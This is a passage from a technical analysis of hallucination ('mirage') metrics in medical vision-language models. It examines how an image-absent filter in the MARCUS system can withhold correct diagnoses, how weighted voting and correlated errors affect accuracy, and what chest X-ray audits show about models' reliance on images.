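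The definition counts only invented disease, so it leaves out invented normal findings, which can hurt patients by delaying treatment. GPT-5's invented report of a normal chest X-ray would not count, because it contains no positive finding. It also would not count if a model ignored an ECG that showed a heart attack and described a healthy heart.

The guide's wording also differs slightly from its code. Under the wording, a mirage requires the response without the image to be similar to the response with it, or more confident, but the code checks only that both responses are positive. If a model reported a heart attack with the image and an irregular rhythm without it, the code would count a mirage even though the findings differ.

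The developers write that MARCUS achieves a 0% mirage rate "by design", because the orchestrator suppresses responses that are similar with and without the image. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the metric counts wrong answers that stay positive when the image is removed. If the filter removes every repeated positive answer, no mirages remain to count, however many correct answers it also removes.

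A system that refused every question or declared every heart healthy would also have a mirage rate of 0%, because it would report no positive findings, but it wouldn't be useful. Adding disclaimers could also lower the rate if they led the AI labeller to mark a response as uncertain instead of positive, even though the doctor would still see the false finding.

A measured 0% would still mean that the filter is strict enough to catch every repeated false alarm in the test. But a stricter filter is likely to withhold more correct answers. The tables also don't give the number of questions behind the 0%. With 300 questions, for example, the true rate could be as high as about 1%.

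It also isn't clear how the developers measured the mirage rate. The guide's example command for the mirage test sends questions directly to the ECG model, as in the accuracy tests. Unless the test program adds the orchestrator's checks, that command measures the mirage rate of the ECG model alone. The comparison with GPT-5 Thinking and the others has a similar problem, because it compares a system that has a filter with models that don't. Running MARCUS's component models with and without the filter would show how much the filter contributes, and putting the same filter around GPT-5 Thinking would show whether MARCUS's specialised training matters.

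### Correct findings that meet the same filter

The orchestrator has no access to the correct answer when it applies the filter, so it can check only whether the response stayed the same. The table shows what happens if it withholds every unchanged response.

| Finding with the image | Finding without the image | Patient has the finding | Counts as a mirage if released | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
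| Positive | Positive | No | Yes | Withholds a false alarm |
| Positive | Positive | Yes | No | Withholds a correct diagnosis |
| Negative | Negative | No | No | Withholds a correct all-clear |
| Negative | Negative | Yes | No | Withholds a missed diagnosis |
| Positive | Negative | No | No | Releases a false alarm |

The mirage rate covers only the first row. Its denominator consists of questions whose correct answer is negative, so it excludes correct diagnoses. The filter could withhold every correct diagnosis that a component model repeats without the image, and the mirage rate would not change.

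The wording of medical questions makes such repetition likely. One open-ended question in *MARCUS Evaluation Framework* asks the model to describe "the pattern and distribution of late gadolinium enhancement", the bright area that scar tissue forms on an MRI scan after an injection of dye. The question implies that the patient has some enhancement, so a model without the scan will probably describe some. If it guesses a common pattern that the patient does have, its guess will match the correct reading.

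Doctors' real questions often contain similar hints. A cardiologist who suspects a heart attack will mention chest pain when asking about the ECG, and chest pain makes a heart attack more likely whatever the ECG shows. The more accurate the doctor's suspicion, the more often a correct reading will match what the model would have guessed without the image. A filter that relies on the image-absent response could therefore discard more correct answers in typical cases than in surprising ones, where the scan contradicts the expectation and changes the answer.

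Neither the README nor the evaluation guide reports how many correct answers the filter withheld. The abstract of AshleyLab's paper describes the system as resistant to mirages and gives an accuracy of 70% on questions about several tests, but it does not mention a refusal rate. Whether the 70% figure limits how many correct answers could have been lost depends on how the developers scored refusals.

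### How refusals could disappear from the score

The AI judge in *MARCUS Evaluation Framework* gives each multiple-choice answer one of three labels: correct, incorrect or excluded. Accuracy is then:

Accuracy = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect)

The "excluded" label is for ambiguous questions, ambiguous reference answers and images too poor to answer from. There is no label for refusals, so the judge must put them under one of the other labels.

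Suppose the probe was running, the judge marked refusals as incorrect, and there were no other exclusions. With an accuracy of 70%, wrong answers and refusals make up the other 30% of questions. In the worst case, all of these were correct answers that the filter withheld. Without the filter, the system would then have answered all 100 of every 100 questions correctly. The filter would have suppressed 30 of those correct answers, so the false suppression rate cannot be higher than 30%.

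If the judge excluded refusals instead, the accuracy doesn't show how many correct answers were lost. A system that answered all 100 questions and got 70 right would score 70%, and so would a system that refused 50 and got 35 of the other 50 right. A judge could easily exclude a refusal by mistake, because a response such as "the image does not support a confident answer" sounds like a complaint about image quality.

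The published accuracies don't show whether the filter loses few correct answers or many. At Stanford, the ECG, ultrasound and MRI models scored 87%, 67% and 88%. If every question about several tests required all three models to be right, and their errors were independent, the system would score 0.87 × 0.67 × 0.88, or about 51%. It scored 70%, which suggests that many questions needed only one or two of the tests or that the orchestrator corrected some errors. But 70% is also lower than the ECG and MRI scores, and some of that gap could be correct answers lost to the filter.

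### Questions removed before the test

The developers also removed many of the questions on which false suppression is most likely, using a version of the Mirage study's B-Clean method. Asadi and colleagues removed a question if even one model answered it correctly without the image. The version described in MARCUS's guide removed a question only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all did so. The developers also removed questions with poor images, and a cardiologist reviewed a random 5% of the flagged questions to help set the thresholds.

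Removing questions that can be answered from the text makes sense for measuring how well a model reads scans. But the filter withholds correct answers that a component model can also guess from the text, so removing these questions makes the filter appear to suppress fewer correct answers than it would in a hospital, where nobody screens doctors' questions this way.

Suppose a component model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and 30 of those answers stay the same without the image. The filter withholds these 30, a false suppression rate of 37.5%. If B-Clean first removes 25 of those 30 questions, the model answers 55 of the remaining 75 correctly, and the filter withholds only 5 of those answers. The measured rate falls to about 9%, although neither the model nor the filter has changed.

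How much false suppression B-Clean hides in MARCUS's case depends on which questions it removed. The three general models did not train on the cardiac questions, so they may have missed clues that MARCUS's component models had learned. Questions with those clues would stay in the test, and some false suppression would still be visible. B-Clean also keeps many questions that one or two of the general models could answer from the text, because it removes a question only when all three are right.

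The repository's documents give different figures for how many questions were removed. AshleyLab's README gives the share that remained as 60%, so 40% were removed. *MARCUS Evaluation Framework* lists the removal of about 100,000 of 600,000 ECG questions (17%) and about 15% of the ultrasound and MRI questions, for a total of about 300,000 of 1.9 million (16%).

The two documents may describe different stages or versions of the project. They also differ in the number of random resamples behind the confidence intervals (5,000 in one, 10,000 in the other). The difference between removing 16% and 40% matters more, because if the larger figure is right, the published accuracies cover a much more selective set of questions and are a poorer guide to how often the filter would withhold correct answers in practice.

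The developers could settle most of these questions with data their software already produces. The evaluation program records how many answers the judge excluded, and the mirage test saves each response with and without the image. Combining these with the correct answers, before removing any questions, would give the detection rate and the false suppression rate. It would also show how accurate MARCUS's component models are without images, which is the most direct test of whether their high scores come from reading the scans.

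## How confidence weights combine answers, and how many correct ones a filter can lose

MARCUS's orchestrator combines answers from component models that may not be equally reliable. Decision theorists have shown that, under strict conditions, each vote should count in proportion to the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right. A probe that lowers a model's weight can therefore change the final answer, sometimes from a correct one to a wrong one.

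### The best weight for a vote

In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, Nitzan and Paroush (1982) considered groups whose members share a goal and must choose a course of action, such as the heads of a firm's production, marketing and personnel departments. Some members may be better judges than others. A follow-up paper, *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, lists the conditions for the 1982 result: the members' abilities are known, they vote independently, and they face two symmetric options.

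Now replace the managers with models that answer a yes-or-no question about a scan. A "yes" from a model that is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely when the true answer is yes as when it is no, so it multiplies the odds of yes by nine. A "no" divides them by nine. Every further vote multiplies or divides the odds in the same way, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The weight of a model that is right with probability p is therefore:

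w = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

The system adds up the weights of the models that gave each answer and picks the answer with the larger total. A model that is right half the time gets a weight of zero.

Suppose three models are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time. With natural logarithms, their weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41. The two smaller weights add up to only 1.25, so the vote always follows the 90% model. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that the weighted vote is more accurate than any single model unless one model has at least as much weight as all the others together, as it does here.

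Then the orchestrator repeats the question without the image, the 90% model gives the same answer, and the orchestrator halves that model's weight to 1.10. If the other two models disagree with it, they now win by 1.25 to 1.10. If the 90% model was right, this is false suppression, but a count of refusals would miss it because the user receives an ordinary-looking wrong answer instead of a refusal.

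The 90% model is right while the other two are wrong on 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 10.8%, of questions. It is wrong while the other two are right on 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 4.2%. If the orchestrator halved this model's weight on every question, any two models would outweigh the third, and the vote would become a simple majority. It would lose 108 correct answers per 1,000 questions and gain 42, so accuracy would fall from 90% to 83.4%.

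Halving a log-odds weight takes the square root of the odds, here from 9 to 3, so the orchestrator treats the model as if it were right 75% of the time. That makes sense only if the model's unchanged answers are that much less reliable. In this example, the flip improves accuracy only if they are right less than 78% of the time. A developer could measure how often they are right on questions with known answers and use the result to set the weight, instead of picking a factor such as one half.

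The weights change when there are more than two options. Ai and colleagues show that for K options, the best weight is log((K − 1) × p ÷ (1 − p)). With five options, the 90%, 70% and 60% models get weights of 3.58, 2.23 and 1.79. If the 70% and 60% models agree, they now outvote the 90% model by 4.02 to 3.58, even without a probe. This is because two models with independent errors would seldom pick the same wrong option out of four, although real models often do.

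### Lower weight, no weight or another query

If an answer stays the same without the image, an orchestrator can lower its weight, drop it, or ask again.

An answer with a lowered weight still counts in the vote. In the two-option example, if unchanged answers are as reliable as any others, halving the weight of the 90% model gives 83.4% accuracy on the affected questions. The effect depends on which other models vote. If only one model can read the MRI scan, lowering its weight changes nothing, because no other model can outvote it.

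A hard threshold drops every answer whose score is too low, giving it a weight of zero. In the example, the vote then follows the 70% model, and accuracy on the affected questions falls to 70%. If no other model can answer, the system has to refuse, though these refusals are easy to count. A threshold also treats two nearly identical scores very differently if they fall on opposite sides of it.

A re-query postpones the decision. The orchestrator might ask a narrower question, send an altered image, or try another model. If this cleared three quarters of the flagged correct answers, only a quarter of the original loss would remain, but the system would have to make more calls. The new query must also provide new evidence. Repeating the same question to the same model mostly shows how consistent the model is. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports an analysis of 265,000 answers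 from models that were each asked the same questions 50 times. In one comparison on a graduate-level science test, the answers were highly consistent in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

### Stated confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy

The weight formula requires the true probability that a model is right, but an orchestrator may have only the model's stated confidence. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

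Log-odds weights are very sensitive to overconfidence. If the 70% model gives a confidence of 99%, its weight rises from 0.85 to 4.60, and its answer outweighs the other two combined. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) cites earlier findings that most confidence scores stated by language models fall between 80 and 100, and that vision-language models are severely overconfident when answering questions about images.

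Good calibration on average isn't enough either, because a model's confidence may hardly depend on what it says it saw. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B and a version of it that other researchers had trained to state calibrated confidence. Each model described the image, wrote out its reasoning and answer, and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. When Yang and colleagues replaced the description with a substantially different one, the confidence barely changed (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.1 or less) in about 40% of comparisons for the original model and 82% to 90% for the calibrated one. Confidence was also higher when they hid all of the models' written reasoning than when they hid only part of it.

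Yang and colleagues point out that a model can look well calibrated by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty. Such a model may be right on 80% of the answers it rates at 80%, but its rating doesn't show whether an answer came from a careful reading or a guess. This is a good reason to use a probe, which tests how the model behaves instead of asking how sure it is.

Stated confidence still has some use as a weight. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled 16 answers per question from OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-nano on eight classification tasks. Weighting the votes by stated confidence beat a plain majority, and scores from 0 to 10 worked better than verbal levels. The paper treats this as evidence that the scores rank answers usefully, not that they are calibrated. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*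 (2025) proposes the same kind of vote among one model's samples to reduce the number of samples needed.

The benefit of weighted voting depends on the quality of the confidence scores. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares training methods that produce models of nearly identical accuracy. The models trained to give informative scores consistently gained more from weighted voting.

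These three studies weighted samples from a single model. If that model overstates its confidence by the same factor every time, the factor cancels out. When the votes come from different models, the factors don't cancel, and the model that overstates its confidence most gets the most weight. *MARGIN* (2026) corrects for this by multiplying each model's stated confidence by a factor specific to that model and confidence range, and adding up the corrected scores. Its theorem covers the correction but not correlated errors between models.

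### Models that make the same mistakes

The weight formula also assumes that models make errors independently, but large studies have found that their errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

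Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula to work out how many independent votes a panel is worth:

Effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli tested how well nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. With φ at 0.391, the nine models were worth only 2.18 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Weighting the models by accuracy didn't solve the problem, since the weighting schemes Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one.

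The closest evidence for image questions is *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026), which combined 17 vision-language models from eight families using log-odds weights and tested them on three sets of questions about everyday images. The 17 models were equivalent to 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters.

| Test | Best single model | Log-odds vote | Questions where the vote overruled a correct best model |
|---|---|---|---|
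| VQAv2 (general questions) | 86.3% | 86.7% | 2.5% |
| TextVQA (reading text in images) | 82.9% | 85.9% | 1.5% |
| GQA (multi-step questions) | 64.3% | 64.0% | 6.5% |

The last column measures the kind of loss in the three-model example, where other models outvote a correct answer and no model declines to answer. On GQA, the other models outvoted the best model's correct answer on 6.5% of questions, or about one in ten of those it got right. On VQAv2, the vote raised overall accuracy by 0.4 points. That figure doesn't show the loss of about 2.0 points on questions where the vote overruled the best model, or the gain of about 2.2 points on questions the best model got wrong.

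Changing the weights can recover some of these lost answers and lose others. Bugaud gave each family of models a single vote, which recovered 26% of the overruled answers on VQAv2. But across the whole test, this change turned 404 correct answers into wrong ones and 375 wrong answers into correct ones. A more elaborate method, which learned from labelled examples when to trust a minority answer, beat the log-odds vote on all three tests, and none of these methods used a probe.

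Mixing models from different companies helps only slightly, if at all. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often two checkers accept the same false statement, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false statements fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, joint acceptance rose slightly.

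A system that picks among its models' answers must fail however it weights them if all of them are wrong, as Chen (2026) notes in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* In Chen's test of 67 models on competition mathematics, every model was wrong on 5.2% of problems, more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. On tasks with checkable answers, combining models rarely beat the best single model.

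### Votes on different questions

The voting theory assumes that every model answers the same question, but MARCUS's component models read different heart tests. If the ECG model finds no sign of an old heart attack and the MRI model finds a scar, both can be right, because an old heart attack doesn't always show on an ECG. A vote would treat the two findings as a contradiction.

For findings like these, the weight should be based on how often the finding occurs in patients with the disease and in patients without it, rather than on a single accuracy figure. Suppose an ECG model detects half of all old heart attacks and raises a false alarm in 5% of patients who never had one. A positive finding then adds log(0.50 ÷ 0.05), or 2.30, in favour of an old heart attack. A negative finding adds log(0.50 ÷ 0.95), or −0.64, so the positive finding should count more than three times as much.

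Shared evidence causes the opposite problem. If three models all answer from the wording of the question, the vote counts one piece of evidence three times, even if the answer is right. This may be the best argument for giving less weight to answers that stay the same when the image is removed or altered. But it only justifies counting the shared answer once, not discarding it.

### How many correct answers a matching filter can lose

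Consider the simplest filter, which asks one model each question with and without the image and drops the answer if the two match exactly. Two accuracies set limits on how many correct answers it can lose. Let a be the share of questions that the model gets right with the image, and b the share it gets right without it. The share that it gets wrong at least once is at most (1 − a) + (1 − b), and it gets all the others right both ways. The share right both ways, r, must therefore satisfy:

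max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ r ≤ min(a, b)

These are the Fréchet bounds, a classical result that Gorbett and colleagues apply to the errors two models share. If each question has one correct answer, a model that is right both with the original image and with it removed or altered gives the same answer twice, so the filter drops every such answer.

Suppose a model correctly answers 800 of 1,000 questions with valid images, and 560 of them when the images are removed. Between 360 and 560 questions are then answered correctly both ways, so the filter loses 45% to 70% of the 800 correct answers. The upper limit, 560 ÷ 800, is the ratio that the Mirage study calls the mirage score. Whenever a model does better with images than without, its mirage score is the largest share of its correct answers that this filter could lose.

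These figures also limit how many wrong answers the filter can catch. Suppose 460 answers are right both with and without the image. Then 340 are right only with it, 100 are right only without it, and 100 are wrong both ways. At most 100 of the matching answers are therefore wrong, and fewer if the model's two wrong answers to a question sometimes differ. The filter loses at least 4.6 correct answers for each fabrication it catches, so it is worthwhile only if a fabrication does at least 4.6 times as much harm as a lost correct answer.

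| Right both ways | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers caught, at most | Cost ratio needed, at least | Accuracy of released answers, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 45% | 0 | None is enough | 69% |
| 460 | 57.5% | 100 | 4.6 | 77% |
| 560 | 70% | 200 | 2.8 | 100% |

Without the filter, accuracy is 80%. In the middle row, the filter makes the released answers less accurate, because at least 82% of the answers it drops are right. In the bottom row, which is the best case for the filter, it removes every wrong answer but keeps only 240 of the 800 correct ones.

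Whether a ratio of 4.6 is acceptable depends on the use. An invented cancer that leads to surgery may do far more than 4.6 times as much harm as losing a correct reading that a radiologist then has to redo. If nobody redoes the reading, losing a correct melanoma diagnosis could do as much harm as inventing one.

These numbers are illustrative, but the Mirage study's published results allow a similar calculation for a real model. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without. From these scores alone, the bounds put the loss between 9% and 71% of the answers it got right with images. The B-Clean results narrow this range. B-Clean removed 77.0% of the questions, including all those GPT-5.1 had answered correctly without images. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% with images, which is 3.5% of the whole test. The removed questions must therefore include the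 other 58.0% of the test that it got right with images, as well as the 43.8% it got right without them. Since only 77.0% of the test was removed, these two groups must overlap by at least 24.8% of the test, which is 40% of the answers GPT-5.1 got right with images.

An exact-match filter would therefore have lost between 40% and 71% of GPT-5.1's correct answers on MicroVQA, 37% to 67% on MedXpertQA-MM, and 42% to 63% on MMMU-Pro. These ranges assume that GPT-5.1 would answer the same way in separate runs, and they apply only to benchmark questions.

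A filter that uses graded scores may lose fewer correct answers. It can lower an answer's weight instead of dropping it, and it can compare whole reports, which may differ even when both reach the right diagnosis. The calculation also leaves out failed uploads, where every answer is a fabrication, so there are more fabrications for the filter to catch.

### When the image and the language prior agree

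In the example with 460 answers right both ways, the matching answers were more accurate than the others. This can happen because two imperfect sources, the image and the language prior, support the same answer. But if either source would have been enough on its own, getting the same answer without the image doesn't show whether the model used the image when it was available. Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes and each would have been sufficient alone.

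Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, looked for redundant questions in three established tests. They gave some annotators only the image and the answer options, and others only the question and the options. The researchers labelled a question redundant if most annotators in both groups chose the correct answer. One such question asks for the capital of Wyoming and includes a map highlighting the state. Another asks which pest is damaging a rose bud. The photograph shows clusters of small insects typical of aphids, and aphids are also the obvious guess for anyone who knows roses.

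A model that recognises aphids in a photograph and a model that ignores the photograph will probably both answer "aphids" whether or not the image is included, so the image-absent probe cannot distinguish them.

The framework that Zhang and colleagues use makes this precise. It divides the information about the answer into four parts: R is available from either the image or the text, U(image) only from the image, U(text) only from the text, and S only from the two together. Then:

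Information in the image alone = R + U(image)

Information lost when the image is removed = U(image) + S

R appears in the first line but not in the second. Removing the image leaves the redundant information available in the text, however carefully the model reads that part of the image. The second line is also the conditional mutual information that Ahmed and colleagues say determines how strongly training penalises a model for ignoring images.

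Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the behaviour of 14 models could identify what each question requires. They checked the results against human labels, which describe what people need to answer a question rather than what a model used. A direct comparison of the models' accuracy with and without the image and the question matched the labels 41.5% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. A more elaborate method reached 61.3%. These results suggest that simple comparisons are a rough guide even when they combine many models.

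Replacing the image with one that contradicts the model's prior, such as a rose bud covered with a different pest, is a better test than removing it. If the model names the new pest, it can read such images, and it probably read the original too. However, it is difficult to find or make a suitable image for every question.

### Is a correct but ungrounded answer worth keeping?

Some of the correct answers that a filter drops really are guesses. Researchers disagree about whether losing them is a cost.

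One view is that removing a correct answer is no loss if the model guessed it without using the image, because the user asked for a reading of the image. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) describes relying mainly on priors from the training data as "cheating", and presents a model designed to make this harder. A guess based on priors is right in typical cases but fails in unusual ones, which are often the reason for taking a picture. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tests models on images that contradict expectations. On the medical images, GPT-5 was right 31.5% of the time and gave the expected but wrong answer 66.3% of the time. On counting questions, it gave the expected wrong answer 84.5% of the time.

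A correct guess can also mislead. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 70% chance that a patient has pneumonia, and a model outputs "pneumonia" because the question mentions fever and a cough. The doctor already took those symptoms into account. If the doctor believes the model read the X-ray and is right 90% of the time, the doctor's estimate rises from 70% to 95% without any new evidence.

The opposing view is that prior knowledge is legitimate evidence. People use context to read a blurred sign, and a good radiologist considers how common a disease is. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that models shift their reliance between image and text in the right direction as the reliability of each changes, though less well than an ideal observer would. Suppressing priors can also lower accuracy on ordinary tests, where the priors hold. *Overcoming Language Priors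 in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (2018), which trains a model to defeat a second model that sees only the question, reports smaller drops on these tests than earlier methods for reducing bias, but still a drop in some settings.

*Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* (2025) separates the priors a model needs to write fluently from those that cause hallucinations. It compares the model's next-word predictions across different images. It treats a prior as essential and leaves it alone if the predictions stay almost the same, and treats it as harmful if they differ. A counterfactual probe, by contrast, treats an unchanged answer as suspect. Both approaches can be reasonable, because the word "the" should not depend on the image but a diagnosis should. A long medical report contains both kinds of text, so a similarity score for the whole report will mix them.

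The case for withholding guesses is strong for medical readings, because the doctor's judgement already includes much of the prior knowledge behind those guesses. It is weaker when the user only wants the most likely answer, such as the name of a garden pest. Neither view justifies dropping a grounded answer that happens to match the prior. A developer who considers lost guesses harmless would still need to estimate how many of the dropped answers were grounded, for instance by testing a sample with contradictory images.

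## Audits of medical models: what an unchanged answer does and does not show

Hospitals hold many thousands of chest X-rays with known findings, so it is easy to find a scan that contradicts a model's answer. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used such scans to test eight systems with publicly available weights: five vision-language models, two language models that received only the question, and a simple classifier that received only the image. They asked 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most about whether a finding such as pneumonia was present, and changed the X-ray while keeping each question the same.

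Three of the five vision-language models clearly used the X-rays. But when shown a new scan for which the opposite answer was correct, even these three repeated about half of the answers they had originally gotten right.

### What each change should do to a grounded answer

Whether an unchanged answer is suspicious depends on how the image changed. If two patients both have pneumonia, a model asked whether each X-ray shows it should answer "yes" both times. An orchestrator that swapped in scans at random and flagged every repeated answer would penalise correct answers.

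The table covers the changes that Lotfinia and colleagues made and two that other auditors use.

| Change to the image | What a grounded answer should do | Why a correct answer may behave differently |
|---|---|---|
| Another patient's scan, same finding status | Stay the same | The model misreads the second scan |
| Another patient's scan, opposite status | Reverse | The model misreads the second scan |
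| Black box over the relevant region | Change or become a refusal | Evidence remains outside the box |
| Black box of equal size elsewhere | Stay the same | The box covers other evidence or confuses the model |
| No image, a blank image or noise | Become a refusal | The model's default answer happens to be correct |
| Original image cut into patches and scrambled | Change or become a refusal | Texture alone is enough to answer |
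| Very similar image with a different correct answer (a "hard negative") | Change | The model cannot tell the two images apart |

### Correct answers that survive a contradictory scan

For the swaps, Lotfinia and colleagues count only questions that a system first answered correctly:

Same-label stability = correct answers that stay the same with a same-status scan ÷ correct answers

Opposite-label flip rate = correct answers that change with an opposite-status scan ÷ correct answers

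Swap specificity premium = flip rate − (1 − stability)

The premium subtracts the changes that any new scan would cause. It is zero for a system that gives the same answer to every X-ray.

| Model | Unchanged, same status | Changed, opposite status | Premium | Unchanged with no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 points | Declined every question |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 points | 42.4% |
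| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 points | 64.3% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 points | 86.0% |

The fifth vision-language model, LLaVA-Med-7B, said "yes" to every question it answered, whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the finding status stayed the same as when it reversed.

An orchestrator doesn't have the correct answer, but it could still run a version of the opposite-status test with a library of scans whose findings are known. If the model reports pneumonia, the orchestrator would query it again with a scan that shows no pneumonia, and vice versa. If the model gives the same answer for the second scan, the orchestrator would withhold the original answer.

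In the audit, MedGemma-1.5-4B correctly answered 1,249 of 1,852 questions about findings. When the model is right, the substitute has the opposite status to the original, and 46.5% of correct answers stay the same, so the filter would withhold an estimated 581 of them. When the model is wrong, the substitute has the same status as the original, and the published rates of change imply that the filter would catch between 320 and 418 of the 603 wrong answers. Accuracy among the released answers would rise from 67% to between 70% and 78%.

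The filter would also discard a larger share of correct answers for some diseases than for others. The four systems that used the image reversed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), but three of them reversed fewer than 6% of their correct answers about atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung). The filter would therefore discard almost all of those three systems' correct answers about atelectasis, and an average over all findings would hide this.

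A reversed answer is also imperfect evidence. The two scans can differ in other diseases, or in devices such as chest tubes, and a model might respond to one of those differences instead of the finding. Some labels are also wrong because software extracted them from radiology reports.

Overall accuracy is an even weaker measure of image use. The language model MedGemma-27B-text scored 55.3% on the full set of questions without seeing any X-ray, ahead of two of the five vision-language models. On the part of the test where every patient had the finding, it scored 91.8% because it nearly always answers "yes". On the questions that require the image, Gemma-4-26B beat it by 10.4 points of balanced accuracy, which is the average of a system's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and its accuracy on those whose correct answer is "no".

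### Default answers decide what the probe removes

An image-absent filter has a false suppression rate of 42% for MedGemma-1.5-4B, 64% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 86% for Mistral (last column of the results table).

The correct answers a filter suppresses depend on the model's default answer. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat, Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma answered "no" whenever they answered at all. A filter that withholds answers unchanged by these substitutions would withhold the correct all-clears and release every "yes", including false alarms. Its results would not show whether the model had used the X-ray.

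Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, found similar default answers by gradually degrading images until they were black. They tested a version of MedGemma on questions it had first answered correctly and confidently. The model diagnosed actinic keratosis, a precancerous growth, every time a black image replaced one of 346 skin photographs. A filter that withholds any answer that stays the same on a black image would therefore withhold all 64 correct diagnoses of actinic keratosis in the sample and none of the other 282 correct diagnoses. On the radiology test VQA-RAD, 37 of 128 answers stayed correct at every level of noise and on the black image, and 34 of those 37 were "no".

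The order of the answer options also affected the results. For 256 photographs of the retina, MedGemma declined to answer every time the image was black, but it never declined after Hao and Floresca moved the option to decline to a different place in the list. With the original VQA-RAD images, it answered "no" to 66% of 120 questions in one order and "yes" to 78% in the reverse order. An orchestrator should therefore keep the options in the same order in both queries, and its developer should measure false suppression under several orders.

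Withholding correct answers is sometimes reasonable. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (2026) reports that HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL answered "no" to all 864 questions about pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, although half of the X-rays showed one. A filter that removed this constant answer would withhold 432 correct all-clears along with 432 missed diagnoses. Doctors would lose nothing useful, because a model that always answers "no" gives no information about the patient.

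### Radiologists also keep their answers when the evidence is masked

Covering the relevant part of the X-ray seems like a more precise test, but it needs a control because covering any part can change the answer. Lotfinia and colleagues used 452 questions for which a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding. Blacking out the box changed 30% of Gemma's correct answers, 34% of MedGemma's and 18% of Qwen's. A black box of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirrored position on the other side of the chest, changed 10%, 15% and 14%. Only the difference between the two rates is evidence that the model relied on the marked region, and for Qwen it is 4 percentage points.

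Two radiologists read 100 of the same X-rays with and without the masks. With the marked region hidden, one kept 62% of their correct answers and the other kept 87%. A filter that required answers to change would have discarded most of each radiologist's correct answers.

The radiologists were told to use the rest of the image when a box hid what they needed, and many findings leave signs in more than one place. The boxes were also imprecise. Two radiologists reviewed a sample of 120, and one judged that 58 covered the finding's main location, while the other put the number at 47. The same problems would affect a defence that masks regions of an image while answering a user.

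Qwen's average confidence was 82% for correct answers that changed when the mask was applied and 94% for those that didn't, and the other systems that used the image showed the same pattern. An orchestrator that weighted answers by confidence would therefore favour the answers that didn't change.

*MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores answers about masked regions more strictly. Four radiologists helped to build and check its test of 300 medical cases. Every question includes an option to decline or correct the question, and when the relevant region is masked, only this option counts as correct. The test measures grounding as accuracy with only that region visible minus accuracy with that region masked.

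This difference can be misleading. A model that ignores images, never declines, and is right 60% of the time from the wording alone would score 60% with only the region visible and 0% with the region masked, a difference of +60 points. None of the 16 vision-language models in the audit scored that high. The independent radiologist who took the test scored only +4.5 points, because they did well under both conditions. Jiang and colleagues interpret GPT-5.4-nano's −27.1 points as a sign that it answers from priors, but declining too often would also produce a negative score. Their overall score partly corrects for this by combining the difference with accuracy on the masked images.

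*MedVIGIL*'s trap questions are easier to interpret. Each contains a false premise that the image contradicts, and any response that accepts the premise counts as a "silent failure". The radiologist failed on 5.8% of traps, while the models' failure rates ranged from 22.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Qwen3.5-9B. The models had the image when they failed, so these rates measure something different from a test that removes it.

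The test results also give an upper limit on how often a model declined valid questions. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7% of the original questions correctly, so it declined at most 21.3%. For GPT-5.4-nano, which got 31.7% right, the limit is 68.3%.

### Scores for visual reliance, and the filter hidden in them

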